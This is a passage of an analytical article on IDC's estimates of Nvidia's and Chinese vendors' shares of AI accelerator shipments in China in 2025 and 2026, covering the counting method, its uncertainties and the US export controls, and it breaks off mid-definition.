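# Nvidia's Share of China's AI Chip Market in 2025: IDC's Figures, Their Causes and What They Measure

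## What are AI accelerators, and who buys and sells them in China?

Vendors shipped about 4 million AI accelerators in China in 2025, and 55% of them were Nvidia's, according to the research firm International Data Corporation (IDC). Chinese companies, led by Huawei, supplied 41%. Reuters reported these figures on April 1, 2026, in an article that the Khaleej Times also ran as *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). In IDC's next count, for January to June 2026, Nvidia's share was 34%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

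### The hardware

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which consists mostly of repeatedly multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary computer's central processor has at most a few hundred cores, each designed to work quickly through varied instructions. An accelerator has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that work in parallel. This suits table multiplication because each entry in the result can be calculated independently of the others.

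An AI chip is a piece of silicon a few centimeters across. Vendors mount it with its memory on a board or module and sell the result as a card, the unit IDC counts. A server is a computer that many users share over a network, and a typical AI server holds eight cards alongside its ordinary processors. A data center is a building full of servers, with the power, cooling and cabling to run them. The industry uses these terms loosely. TrendForce's *Hurdles in Acquiring NVIDIA's High-End Products* (2024), a survey of Chinese chip designers, uses "AI chip" and "accelerator card" interchangeably, although one card can contain more than one piece of silicon.

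Accelerators come in two broad classes. GPUs (graphics processing units) were first made for drawing images, but programmers later found that their parallel hardware also handled other heavy arithmetic well. Nvidia and its American rival AMD dominate this class. IDC puts all other accelerators under "other accelerated", as Seminara and Fernandez (2025) explain in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Increased 61% During the Third Quarter of 2025*. That category covers FPGAs, whose circuits a customer can reconfigure after manufacture, and ASICs, whose circuits the designer fixes for a particular purpose. TrendForce lists Huawei, Alibaba and Cambricon as ASIC designers, and Hygon as a Chinese designer of GPUs.

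A narrower design can use less power and cost less, but researchers may invent a kind of model that the chip runs badly. In practice, GPUs and narrower chips overlap. Nvidia's data-center GPUs now devote much of their silicon to multiplying tables of numbers, and engineers can program Huawei's Ascend chips for many different models. Whether a chip is classed as a GPU is therefore a poor guide to its speed. In China, the class does roughly indicate whether the chip's maker is Chinese, because Chinese companies dominate the non-GPU class. That class reached 1.016 million units in the first half of 2026 and overtook GPUs, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

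Customers use accelerators for training and inference. Training builds a model from data by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model for users.

Training a large model takes so much arithmetic that the work has to be split among many cards. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 6.3 trillion trillion operations. A card that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would take about 500 years. Ten thousand such cards would take about 18 days if they never had to wait for one another. In practice, the cards must repeatedly combine the adjustments each has calculated before they can continue, so slow links between them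 leave expensive chips idle.

Memory is often the bottleneck in inference. To produce one token, a card has to read essentially all of the same model's parameters, or 70 billion bytes if each takes up one byte. A card whose memory delivers 3.5 trillion bytes per second can do that 50 times a second, so a single user gets at most 50 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic units are. Operators get around this by serving many users with each read of the parameters, but every conversation also takes up memory. Designers therefore place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips, right beside the processor. For the same reason, a card with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory can be a good choice for inference even if it is a poor one for training.

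### From designer to buyer

Nvidia designs its chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them under contract. Huawei designs its Ascend chips and relies mainly on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, to make them. Market-share figures count a card under the company that sells it, regardless of who made the chip. Cambricon's MLU 290, for example, counts as a Chinese product, though TrendForce notes that it used TSMC's manufacturing process.

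Server makers then build the cards into machines. In 2022, Inspur, H3C and Nettrix led China's accelerated server market by revenue, with a combined share of more than 60%, according to IDC data in Li Panpan's *IDC: China's accelerated server market will reach $16.4 billion in 2027*. When companies were ranked by number of servers shipped, the top three included Kunqian instead of H3C.

Li reports that internet companies bought nearly half of these servers in 2022. These companies include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which use accelerators in their own products and rent them out through cloud services. Purchases in telecommunications, manufacturing, education and services started from a smaller base, and grew by more than 50% in each sector that year. Governments also buy accelerators. Local authorities across China have been building "intelligent computing centers", which are publicly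 backed data centers for AI work, and the central government started a new round of spending on AI infrastructure in 2025.

Several Chinese companies fill more than one role in this chain. Huawei puts Ascend chips into its own Atlas servers. Alibaba owns the chip designer T-Head, and Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin started by supplying Baidu's search engine. TrendForce reported in 2024 that Tencent kept its Zixiao chip for internal use and earned money by renting out computing power. China's "AI chip market" therefore includes some chips that move between parts of the same company, and a buyer's choice of these chips is weak evidence of how they would fare in open competition.

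### CUDA

Nvidia also has an advantage in software. Programmers use its GPUs through CUDA, which it released in 2007. CUDA includes extensions to ordinary programming languages, a compiler that turns code into instructions for the chip, and libraries of routines that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for each generation of hardware. AI researchers rarely write CUDA code directly. They usually use a framework such as PyTorch, which translates a description of a model into calls to those libraries.

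CUDA officially runs only on Nvidia's chips, so a company that moves to Ascend has to use Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Standard operations may carry over with few changes, since PyTorch can work with CANN through an adapter. But engineers have to rewrite the company's custom routines, tune them again for the new hardware, and work out why a training run that was stable on one chip fails on another. They also lose the benefit of years of other people's bug fixes and published code, nearly all of which was written for Nvidia hardware. IDC (2025) put Nvidia at over 90% of worldwide shipments of GPU servers in the last quarter of 2024. A share that large sustains itself because developers write software for the hardware most people use.

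Large buyers can afford to break this tie, though, because rewriting a software library costs about the same for a hundred cards as for a hundred thousand. The expense per card is therefore small for a company of Alibaba's size and heavy for a startup. Switching also costs less for inference, where engineers adapt a finished model once and then run it unchanged for months. One would therefore expect domestic chips to win inference work at big companies first, and experimental training last.

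### The market in dollars

IDC reports sales of accelerated servers, meaning servers with an accelerator inside. Sales in China came to $6.7 billion in 2022, up 24% from 2021. GPU servers accounted for 89% of that total. IDC expected the market to reach $16.4 billion in 2027.

The market took in almost that much in the first half of 2025. IDC puts the figure at $16 billion, more than double the same period of 2024, according to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (Oct. 10)* (2025). That is nearly five times the average half-year of 2022. IDC now projects more than $140 billion for 2029, but its forecast for 2027 was so far off that it is hard to put much weight on the new one, except as a sign that IDC expects growth to continue.

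These sums are much larger than what Nvidia and Huawei receive for chips, because IDC counts the price of the whole server, including its memory, disks and bundled software (*Worldwide Server Market Revenue Grew 19.8% Year Over Year*, 2020). *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reports that the average GPU server worldwide cost about $118,600 in the second quarter of 2025 and nearly $170,200 a year later, while the number shipped fell by 10.8%. It attributes the price increase mainly to memory prices and component shortages. China spent $26.4 billion on servers of every kind, with and without accelerators, in the second quarter of 2026, which was 16% of the world total, compared with 67% for the United States.

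### How IDC estimates shipments

Nvidia reports revenue but does not publish how many cards it ships to China, and Huawei's annual reports give no count of Ascend cards. Outsiders therefore have to estimate market shares, and IDC has sold such estimates since 1964. It has more than 1,000 analysts and sells subscriptions to its "trackers", which are regularly updated databases of shipments and revenue.

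In *We examine how IDC operates in NZ* (Mitchell, 2015), IDC's managing director for Australia and New Zealand describes the firm's method. Analysts collect data from vendors, distributors, resellers and buyers, and check these sources against each other within the country. A parallel regional process provides another check. Vendors also pay IDC to see their own market share and their competitors'. Mitchell adds that some companies have tied executives' bonuses to the results, which gives the people who supply the data an interest in what it shows.

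*PC sales estimates: How the sausage gets made* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2014) gives a less flattering account from an anonymous former IDC researcher. In the late 1990s, the researcher said, his team usually started from the vendors' own guidance and adjusted it. In 1998 he instead counted parts at "choke points" in the supply chain, where there were so few suppliers that a definitive count was possible. He found 20 million processors that matched no computer in IDC's data, in a market of about 100 million. By his account, his colleagues explained the surplus away to preserve the historical growth rates, and used the "others" category to make the totals add up. He told customers to trust the numbers for major vendors and little else.

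This is one person's memory of a different product from more than 25 years ago. AI accelerators should be easier to count than PCs in some ways. There are few vendors. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters story, reports that IDC followed 11 Chinese chipmakers in its count for the first half of 2026. HBM is also a natural choke point, because it comes from a handful of manufacturers. But US export controls give some sellers and buyers reasons to hide what they do, and a smuggled card would not appear in any vendor's guidance.

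At least one IDC estimate for a large vendor, again in consumer computers, can be checked against the vendor's own figure. IDC estimated that Apple shipped 4.982 million Macs in the third quarter of 2014. Apple then announced that it had sold 5.52 million, so the estimate was almost 10% too low, as Elmer-DeWitt (2014) reported in *Research giant IDC lowballed Apple's Mac sales by 9.7%*. The growth estimate was further off, at 8.9% against an actual 18%. If IDC had undercounted Nvidia's Chinese shipments in 2025 by the same proportion and got everyone else right, Nvidia's true share would be about 57%. The ranking would stay the same, but similar errors could change the order of small vendors whose shares are a point or two apart.

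IDC itself uses a far tighter margin than this. In its AI infrastructure tracker, it declares a tie only when two shares differ by 0.1% or less, according to the *Tracker Citation Guidelines* that IDC (2025) gives its clients. This margin is a convention for ranking companies, not a measure of accuracy. The guidelines also require clients who quote figures for China to replace competitors' names with "Company A" and "Company B". The named shares for 2025 are public because Reuters saw the report.

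IDC's total also depends on what it counts as a shipment. *Missing: 77 million mobile phones* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2010) notes that IDC counted phones sold into the distribution channel, while its competitor Gartner counted phones sold to final users. For one quarter of 2010, IDC counted 340.5 million phones and Gartner 417 million. Gartner attributed most of the gap to unbranded phones. The different definitions cannot explain it, because sales into the channel would normally be the larger number. But if IDC treats accelerators as it treated phones, a card still in a distributor's warehouse at the end of December 2025 is part of the 4 million.

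## What did IDC count in 2025?

IDC's total of about 4 million cards covers Nvidia, AMD and the Chinese chipmakers. The original Reuters story, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks* (Pan and Chen, 2026), gives units for Nvidia, AMD and the four largest Chinese vendors. It gives only percentages of Chinese shipments for Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, so their card counts in the table are calculated from those percentages.

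| Vendor | Cards shipped in China, 2025 | Share of market | Share of Chinese shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 2.2 million | 55% | – |
| AMD | about 160,000 | 4% | – |
| Chinese vendors, total | 1.65 million | 41% | 100% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 49% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 6.6% | 16% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 2.9% | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 2.9% | 7% |
| Hygon | roughly 82,000 | 2.1% | 5% |
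| MetaX | roughly 66,000 | 1.6% | 4% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | roughly 50,000 | 1.2% | 3% |
| Unnamed Chinese vendors | roughly 140,000 | 3.6% | 9% |

IDC's counts for Nvidia, AMD and the Chinese vendors add up to 4.01 million cards. Nvidia's 2.2 million is 54.9% of that, and the Chinese vendors' 1.65 million is 41.1%. The published percentages are therefore shares of units, with no weighting for price or speed, even though Pan and Chen call the total the "AI accelerator server market". The sum also leaves no share for other foreign vendors. Intel sells AI accelerators too, so IDC either left it out or counted too few of its cards to show up after rounding.

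Nvidia shipped 2.7 cards for each one Huawei shipped. Huawei shipped 812,000 cards, almost as many as the 838,000 from all the other Chinese vendors combined.

Reuters gave the small vendors' percentages as shares of shipments by Chinese vendors, not of the whole market. Hygon's 5% on that basis is about 2% of the market. In IDC's next report, Hygon had 3% of the whole market, according to 凤凰网. Its share therefore grew, though comparing the 5% directly with the 3% would suggest a decline.

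The 140,000 cards from unnamed vendors are what remains after subtracting everyone else's, so rounding in the other figures affects this one. A reported 5%, for example, could be anything from 4.5% to 5.5%. With rounding, the remainder is between about 110,000 and 175,000. If IDC followed the same number of Chinese chipmakers in 2025 as in its next report (11), then four companies shared it, averaging about 35,000 cards each. That is fewer than Iluvatar CoreX shipped, as one would expect if Pan and Chen listed the vendors by size.

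The table also allows a rough split by chip type. 虎嗅网's *大厂醒悟了，卷模型不如卖芯片* (2026), which draws on IDC's next report, classes Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon as non-GPU vendors. Together they shipped 1.31 million cards in 2025, or a third of the market. The GPU vendors Nvidia, AMD, Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX shipped about 2.56 million, or 64%, so GPUs had a clear majority whichever class the unnamed vendors belong to.

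### How the figures became public

IDC does not appear to have published the report that Reuters reviewed, and Pan and Chen report only some of its numbers. Reuters corrected the story "to clarify attribution", but the figures in the corrected story match those in the Khaleej Times copy. Other outlets took their numbers from Reuters, so their agreement does not confirm that IDC's estimates are right, or even that Reuters copied them correctly.

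Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* miscopies Reuters, giving T-Head 256,000 units instead of 265,000. The correct figure appears in both copies of the Reuters text and in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. The error lowers T-Head's count by 9,000 cards but does not change its rank. More seriously, the Tom's Hardware article calls the 1.65 million Chinese units "AI GPUs", although at least 79% of them belong to IDC's non-GPU class. It also compares Nvidia's 55% with an earlier share of 95%, which it attributes to Nvidia rather than IDC.

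### IDC's definitions

No public IDC document appears to define what the 4 million includes. The nearest substitute is IDC's definitions for its Worldwide Quarterly Server Tracker, a separate product that counts servers. IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Value Will Reach 366 billion in 2025* (2025) classifies a server as non-accelerated if the customer buys the cards directly from an accelerator vendor and installs them.

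If IDC built its Chinese card count from its server data, it would have missed those self-installed cards. The undercount would probably be small for the largest buyers, which tend to order complete servers, but it could be larger for small companies that buy a few Nvidia cards from unofficial dealers and put them into machines they already own.

IDC has categories that could settle the matter. Its 2024 taxonomy of accelerated computing has separate headings for accelerators installed by the factory, a reseller or the end user, as well as for the type of buyer and the location of the machine. It also lists "attach rate", which usually means the number of accelerators per server. An analyst could multiply that rate by the number of servers to estimate cards, but any error in the rate would carry over to the vendor's total. The 25-page document costs $7,500, and IDC shows non-customers only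 the contents list. The headings alone don't show how IDC treated such cards in China.

AMD's 160,000 cards may include FPGAs that are of little use for large language models. IDC's research on China covers FPGAs as well as GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *China AI Server Market Expected to Quintuple In Size*, and AMD has sold FPGAs since it bought their maker, Xilinx, in 2022.

IDC's report on the first half of 2026 seems to continue the same series, so it is a reasonable guide to what IDC counted in 2025. 凤凰网 reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in that half, down 44%, which implies 1.21 million in the first half of 2025. 中金在线's *AI芯片行业* (2026) gives IDC's count of all GPU accelerators as 991,000, down 26%, which implies 1.34 million. The difference of about 130,000 would have to come from AMD and the Chinese GPU makers, which is plausible because AMD, Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar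 CoreX shipped about 360,000 in the whole of 2025. These figures are too coarse to rule out a change of definition, but there is no sign of a large one.

### What the unit count leaves open

Four questions about the count could change how one reads Nvidia's 55%. The last column recalculates that share where the published figures allow it.

| Question | Stated by IDC? | Nvidia's share under another answer |
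|---|---|---|
| Do low-end inference cards count like top chips? | Not known which cards IDC includes | No calculation possible without sales by model |
| Is a chip with two dies one unit? | Not known | 46% to 61% at the extremes |
| Does the count include chips that companies make for their own use? | Not known; probably yes | 61% without any T-Head or Kunlunxin cards |
| Does it leave out Chinese companies' data centers abroad? | Not known; Reuters describes shipments "in China" | About 1 point higher per 100,000 Nvidia cards added |

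Vendors sell large chips for training and small cards for jobs such as analyzing video. Any small card that IDC included counted as much toward its vendor's share as an H20, the cut-down chip that Nvidia designed for China. IDC has not disclosed what minimum it set for inclusion, if any.

Server sales offer a rough check on IDC's count. *年销超4600亿元 中国服务器产业强劲增长* (邓 and 黄, 2026) reports that the China Computer Industry Association put sales of AI servers in China at about 761,000 in 2025, worth about 253 billion yuan. IDC's 4 million cards would average 5.3 per server, compared with eight in a typical AI server. The average server cost about 332,000 yuan ($46,000 at 7.2 yuan to the dollar), well under half of IDC's worldwide average for GPU servers in the second quarter of 2025.

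The association's total works out at only about $8,800 per card, including the rest of the server. It would be hard to buy 4 million top chips at that price, so IDC's count probably includes many cheap cards. But the association may define an AI server differently from IDC, and it may value chips that companies supply to themselves at less than the market price. The comparison also doesn't show which vendors' cards were cheap. If they were mostly Chinese, the 41% overstates the Chinese vendors' share of the computing power, but Nvidia also sells small inference cards.

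The second question arises because some chips contain two dies (separate pieces of silicon). Huawei's Ascend 910C has two main processor dies in one package, while the H20 has one. Pan and Chen call Huawei's 812,000 units "AI chips" but use "cards" for most other vendors. If the 812,000 were dies and Huawei put two in every card, it would have shipped 406,000 cards. Nvidia's share would then be 61% and the Chinese vendors' 35%.

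More likely, the reporters were varying their words, because the Chinese total they give in cards includes Huawei's 812,000. The Chinese coverage of IDC's next report does not resolve this. 虎嗅网 and 中金在线 both count accelerators in 颗, a measure word for individual chips, whereas cards would normally take 张. Neither word shows whether a package has one die or two.

If the 812,000 are instead cards, and every Huawei card had two dies, Huawei's total would be 1.62 million dies. Chinese vendors would then have 51% of the dies and Nvidia 46%, so counting dies rather than cards could reverse their order. The 1.62 million is an upper limit, because Huawei also sells Ascend chips with a single processor die.

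The third uncertainty is whether IDC counted chips that companies make for their own use. According to 虎嗅网, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent first refine their chips on their own models, cloud services and applications, then offer them to outside customers. A count of outside sales alone would therefore miss much of what these companies make. T-Head's second place among Chinese vendors suggests that IDC included cards that went to Alibaba's own data centers, but Pan and Chen do not say whether it did. IDC would also find such cards harder to count, because there may be no outside buyer to check with.

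The calculation without T-Head and Kunlunxin removes too much, since both have outside customers. Kunlunxin won between 70% and 100% of several lots in a purchase by the telecom company China Mobile, according to 虎嗅网. But the calculation includes all of Huawei's cards, even though Huawei also runs a cloud service on its own chips. Tencent is not among the seven vendors that Reuters named, so its Zixiao chip could be in the unnamed remainder or missing from the count.

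IDC's figures cover shipments in China, not all the computing power that Chinese companies use. Some of these companies run or rent data centers in other countries, where they can use Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow into China. If "in China" has its ordinary meaning, IDC's total of 4 million cards excludes those used abroad. Adding 100,000 of them would raise Nvidia's share from 55% to 56%, and adding 500,000 would raise it to 60%.

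It is also unclear whether IDC counted cards smuggled into China. 凤凰网 reported that, for the first half of 2026, IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's share, or whether they included the advanced B200 and B300. Pan and Chen do not break down the 2.2 million Nvidia cards for 2025 by model either. If IDC counted only Nvidia's authorized sales, the 2.2 million would exclude smuggled cards, and Nvidia's true share of the cards that entered China would be higher than 55%.

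## How far has Nvidia's share fallen since 2022?

Nvidia's share of the AI accelerators shipped in China probably fell from about 85% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, and then to 34% in the first half of 2026. The last two figures are IDC's. The 85% figure is less reliable because it comes from a trade article that does not name its source, *Global and China AI Server Market Size* (Adrian, 2025). There seems to be no public count of cards for 2023.

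| Period | All cards | Nvidia's cards | Nvidia's share | Huawei's share | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.09 million | about 930,000 | 85% | about 10% | Trade article, source unnamed |
| 2024 | about 2.7 million | at most 1.9 million | at most 70% | – | Reportedly IDC |
| 2025, first half | about 1.9 million | about 1.21 million | about 64% | at least 16% | Calculated from IDC's growth rates |
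| 2025, second half | about 2.1 million | about 990,000 | about 47% | at most 24% | Calculated: full year minus first half |
| 2025, full year | 4.01 million | 2.2 million | 55% | 20% | IDC |
| 2026, first half | 2.008 million | 678,000 | 34% | 28% | IDC |

For most of this period, Nvidia lost share while selling more cards. If the 2022 count is right, its yearly shipments grew by a factor of 2.4 by 2025, while the whole market grew by a factor of 3.7 and other vendors' combined shipments rose from about 160,000 cards to 1.8 million. In 2026, Nvidia's shipments fell along with its share.

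### Where the 95% comes from

Many news stories measure the fall from 95% instead of 85%. The Reuters story on IDC's data doesn't give that figure, and Pan and Chen write only that Nvidia had "held a dominant market share". The 95% comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Axios reported that he told a news conference in Taiwan in May 2025 that the company's share in China had dropped from 95% four years earlier to 50%. Vaid (2025) reports in *US export curbs on AI chips to China 'a failure'* that Huang dated the "nearly 95%" to the beginning of Joe Biden's presidency, in January 2021.

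Both versions date the 95% share to more than a year before the United States began restricting AI chips in 2022. Later accounts date it differently. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* calls 95% Nvidia's "claimed peak" in 2022 and adds that the claim is hard to verify. According to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), Huang later told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% "before the export control". None of these accounts specifies whether he meant cards or revenue, or which rival chips he included.

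A 95% share of all accelerator cards is hard to reconcile with IDC's own server data. Li reported that GPU servers brought in 89% of China's accelerated server revenue in 2022. Li also gives that year's growth rates as 24% for the whole market and 12% for non-GPU servers, which imply that GPU servers had about 88% of revenue in 2021. Nvidia's chips are almost all GPUs, and AMD and a few Chinese companies sold GPUs too. Non-GPU servers were probably also cheaper, since Adrian puts the average Chinese AI server at 40% to 50% of the price of one with Nvidia's A100 chips. The same revenue would then represent more non-GPU cards, which would put Nvidia's share of cards further below 88%.

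Huang could still have been right about a narrower measure of the market. IDC's non-GPU class includes FPGAs, which he may not regard as competitors, and Nvidia's share of spending on chips alone would be higher than its share of spending on whole servers. But he was also arguing that the export controls were "a failure", and a steep fall helps that argument. He described a drop of 45 points by May 2025, about twice the drop in the table between 2022 and the first half of 2025. Part of the difference comes from his 2025 figure, which was 50%, while IDC's data imply about 64%.

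The choice of starting point matters less for the number of cards Nvidia shipped. Even if Nvidia had 95% of the 1.09 million cards in 2022, or 1.04 million, its shipments would still have doubled by 2025.

### The count for 2022 and the gap after it

Adrian introduces the 2022 figures with "Data show" and names no source. The same article credits IDC for other numbers, so IDC may well be the source of these too, but that is a guess. The article is dated September 2025 but treats 2023 as the current year, and it lists the American company HPE among China's domestic server makers. It looks like an older text compiled from other people's material.

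The 2022 count covers cards "in the open market", which probably excludes chips that companies made for their own use. IDC's 2025 count probably includes them. If so, the 85% for 2022 is a little too high to compare with the 55% for 2025. For example, adding 50,000 such cards to the 2022 total would lower Nvidia's share to 81%.

The limited evidence for 2023 suggests that Nvidia held its position in the first year after the controls. According to Adrian, Huawei's share fell below 10% in the first half of that year. GPU servers' share of market revenue rose from 89% to 92%, according to Zhitongcaijing's *In 2023, China's accelerated server market grew 104% year-on-year* (2024).

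Nvidia's share seems to have dropped in 2024. Futunn's *IDC predicts that in 2024, China will see an 87% year-on-year growth* reported IDC's forecast that GPU servers would account for only 74% of revenue that year, in a $19 billion market. IDC also reportedly counted about 2.7 million cards for 2024, 30% of them from Chinese vendors. That would leave Nvidia at most 70%, or about 1.9 million cards, and somewhat less after AMD's share. It would also make the first half of 2025 Nvidia's best half-year in China so far, since 1.9 million cards a year is an average of 950,000 per half.

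### IDC's report of October 2026

Reuters saw IDC's next report in October 2026. *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026) gives the fullest account of the Reuters story. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China between January and June, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from somewhat over 300,000 to 572,000. Nvidia was still the largest vendor, which does not fit Huang's statements that its share has gone to zero.

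T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more than in the first half of 2025. Set against the shares for the whole of 2025, the changes are:

- Nvidia lost 21 points.
- Huawei gained 8 points, Cambricon about 2, and Kunlunxin and Hygon about 1 each.
- T-Head stood still. It shipped 133,000 cards, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026), whose reporter saw the IDC data. That is half of its 265,000 for the whole of 2025, and 6.6% of the market in both periods.
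- AMD and the smaller Chinese vendors together went from about 10% to 19%, a gain of nearly 9 points.

Vendors too small to appear in most news stories took about as much of Nvidia's lost share as Huawei did. Southern Metropolis Daily puts one of them, the Chinese GPU designer Moore Threads, at between 50,000 and 100,000 cards for the half-year. Pan and Chen did not name it for 2025.

The press accounts of the October report give no combined share for Chinese vendors. The published shares of five Chinese vendors add up to 47%, already more than the 41% that all Chinese vendors had in 2025. If AMD kept its 4% share from 2025, the Chinese total would be about 62%.

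劉 also confirms that non-GPU accelerators outsold GPUs for the first time in IDC's count. Non-GPU shipments grew by nearly 80% to 1.016 million, while GPU shipments fell by 26% to 991,000. The fall in GPUs was entirely Nvidia's, so it doesn't show that Chinese buyers are leaving GPUs for another kind of chip. Other GPU vendors' shipments rose from roughly 130,000 cards in the first half of 2025 to 313,000 a year later, and Nvidia's share within the GPU class dropped from about 90% to 68%.

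According to 劉's account, Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon together have 95% of the non-GPU market, which would be 965,000 cards. But their individual figures add up to no more than about 900,000, or 89%. IDC may have meant 95% of revenue, or someone may have made a mistake in relaying the report.

### Splitting 2025 into halves

The 44% fall reported by IDC implies about 1.21 million Nvidia cards in the first half of 2025, which leaves about 990,000 of the year's 2.2 million for the second half.

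The same method puts GPU shipments at about 1.34 million in the first half of 2025. Shipments of non-GPU accelerators have grown by nearly 80% since then, which implies about 570,000 in that half. The total of about 1.9 million cards leaves about 2.1 million of the year's 4.01 million for the second half.

Nvidia therefore had about 64% of the market in the first half of 2025 and about 47% in the second. It outsold all its competitors combined in the first half but probably not in the second, and the 55% figure for the year averages the two. By the time Reuters published that figure in April 2026, Nvidia's share was already well below it.

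Total shipments in the first half of 2026 were only about 5% higher than a year earlier, and slightly lower than in the second half of 2025. Other vendors shipped about 640,000 more cards than a year earlier, while Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer.

Because the published numbers are rounded, the 47% could be anything from about 45% to 49%, which doesn't change the conclusion. Revisions are a bigger concern, because the calculation subtracts a figure implied by the October 2026 report from one in the report that Reuters saw in April, and IDC may have changed its data for 2025 in between.

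IDC has revised its Chinese server data before, or changed what it covers. It first put the accelerated server market at $6.7 billion for 2022. A year later it reported $9.4 billion for 2023 and growth of 104%, which implies $4.6 billion for 2022, nearly a third less than the original figure. The 2022 figure for the non-GPU part fell by about the same proportion, from $700 million to roughly $500 million, so IDC probably changed its definition or method rather than correcting one vendor's figures. The 2024 forecast of $19 billion, at 87% growth, also implies a different 2023 figure, about $10.2 billion instead of $9.4 billion.

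A revision of that size to the card counts would spoil the comparison between halves, but a smaller one would not change much. For example, if the April report had put Nvidia at 1.1 million cards for the first half of 2025 and IDC later raised this to 1.21 million, the second half would come to 1.1 million cards, still just under 50% of the market. The comparison between the first halves of 2025 and 2026 is safer, because IDC made it within a single report.

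### The rest of 2026

According to 劉, IDC expects total shipments to grow by 19% in 2026 and GPU shipments to fall by 9%. Applied to the 2025 totals, those rates give about 4.8 million cards, including 2.3 to 2.5 million GPUs, depending on how many of the unnamed Chinese vendors in the 2025 count make GPUs.

For this forecast to hold, vendors would have to ship about 2.8 million cards between July and December, up from 2 million in the first half. At least 1.3 million of them would be GPUs, up from 991,000. If Nvidia's shipments didn't grow, AMD and the Chinese GPU makers would have to more than double theirs to supply the extra GPUs. IDC therefore seems to have expected some recovery at Nvidia, though its forecasts for this market have been far off before.

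Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in mid-September 2026 that Nvidia's share in China was hard to measure, but that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia on the data Huawei could collect, Southern Metropolis Daily reported. In IDC's count, Nvidia was still 106,000 cards ahead for the first half of the year, but Xu was speaking two and a half months after that period ended, and the gap had been closing quickly. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Nvidia's shipments fell by about 310,000 cards while Huawei's rose by at least 60,000. The same changes over the next half-year would put Huawei well ahead, but IDC cannot publish its count for July to December before 2027.

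## Which chips did US export controls let Nvidia sell to China?

At the start of 2025, the fastest data-center chip that Nvidia could freely sell to China was the H20, which it had designed to fit the US rules. In April the US government stopped those sales as well. It allowed them again over the summer, and in December President Donald Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, which does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as the H20.

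The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricts chips by requiring export licenses and rarely bans one outright. It announces how it will treat license applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses unless the applicant makes an unusually strong case, which works much like a ban in practice. Under "case-by-case review", it considers each application without presuming approval or denial.

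### October 2022: the A100 and H100

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the first general limits on AI chips for China. BIS released it on October 7, 2022, and the chip limits took effect two weeks later. A chip needed a license if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips, apart from its working memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
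- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, came to 4,800 or more.

Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying speed by bit length puts the results on one scale. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give 4,800.

The A100, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, only just met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992 (312 × 16), and its links run at 600 gigabytes per second. Its successor, the H100, far exceeded both limits. BIS had already told Nvidia by letter in August 2022 that the two chips needed licenses, so for Nvidia the October rule mostly confirmed an existing order. BIS would review most license applications under a presumption of denial.

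BIS justified the limits by saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its citizens. It applied the limits to every buyer in China, including civilian companies. It argued in the same rule that "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between its companies and its armed forces, makes it hard to tell which products are for military use.

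The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia kept its chips' computing speed and slowed the links between them. The A800 was an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*. Nvidia made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. Slower links mainly hurt training, and engineers can hide part of the delay by having the cards calculate while data is in transit. The slower links don't affect inference on a single card.

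### October 2023: the A800 and H800

Within a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded that chips just outside its limits were still too useful. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that some of them offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS dropped link speed from the test, so any data-center chip that reached 4,800 now needed a license. This ended sales of the A800 and H800 to China. BIS also added a measure that its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, describes as "designed to preempt future workarounds".

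The rule defines the two measures as follows:

Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second × bit length

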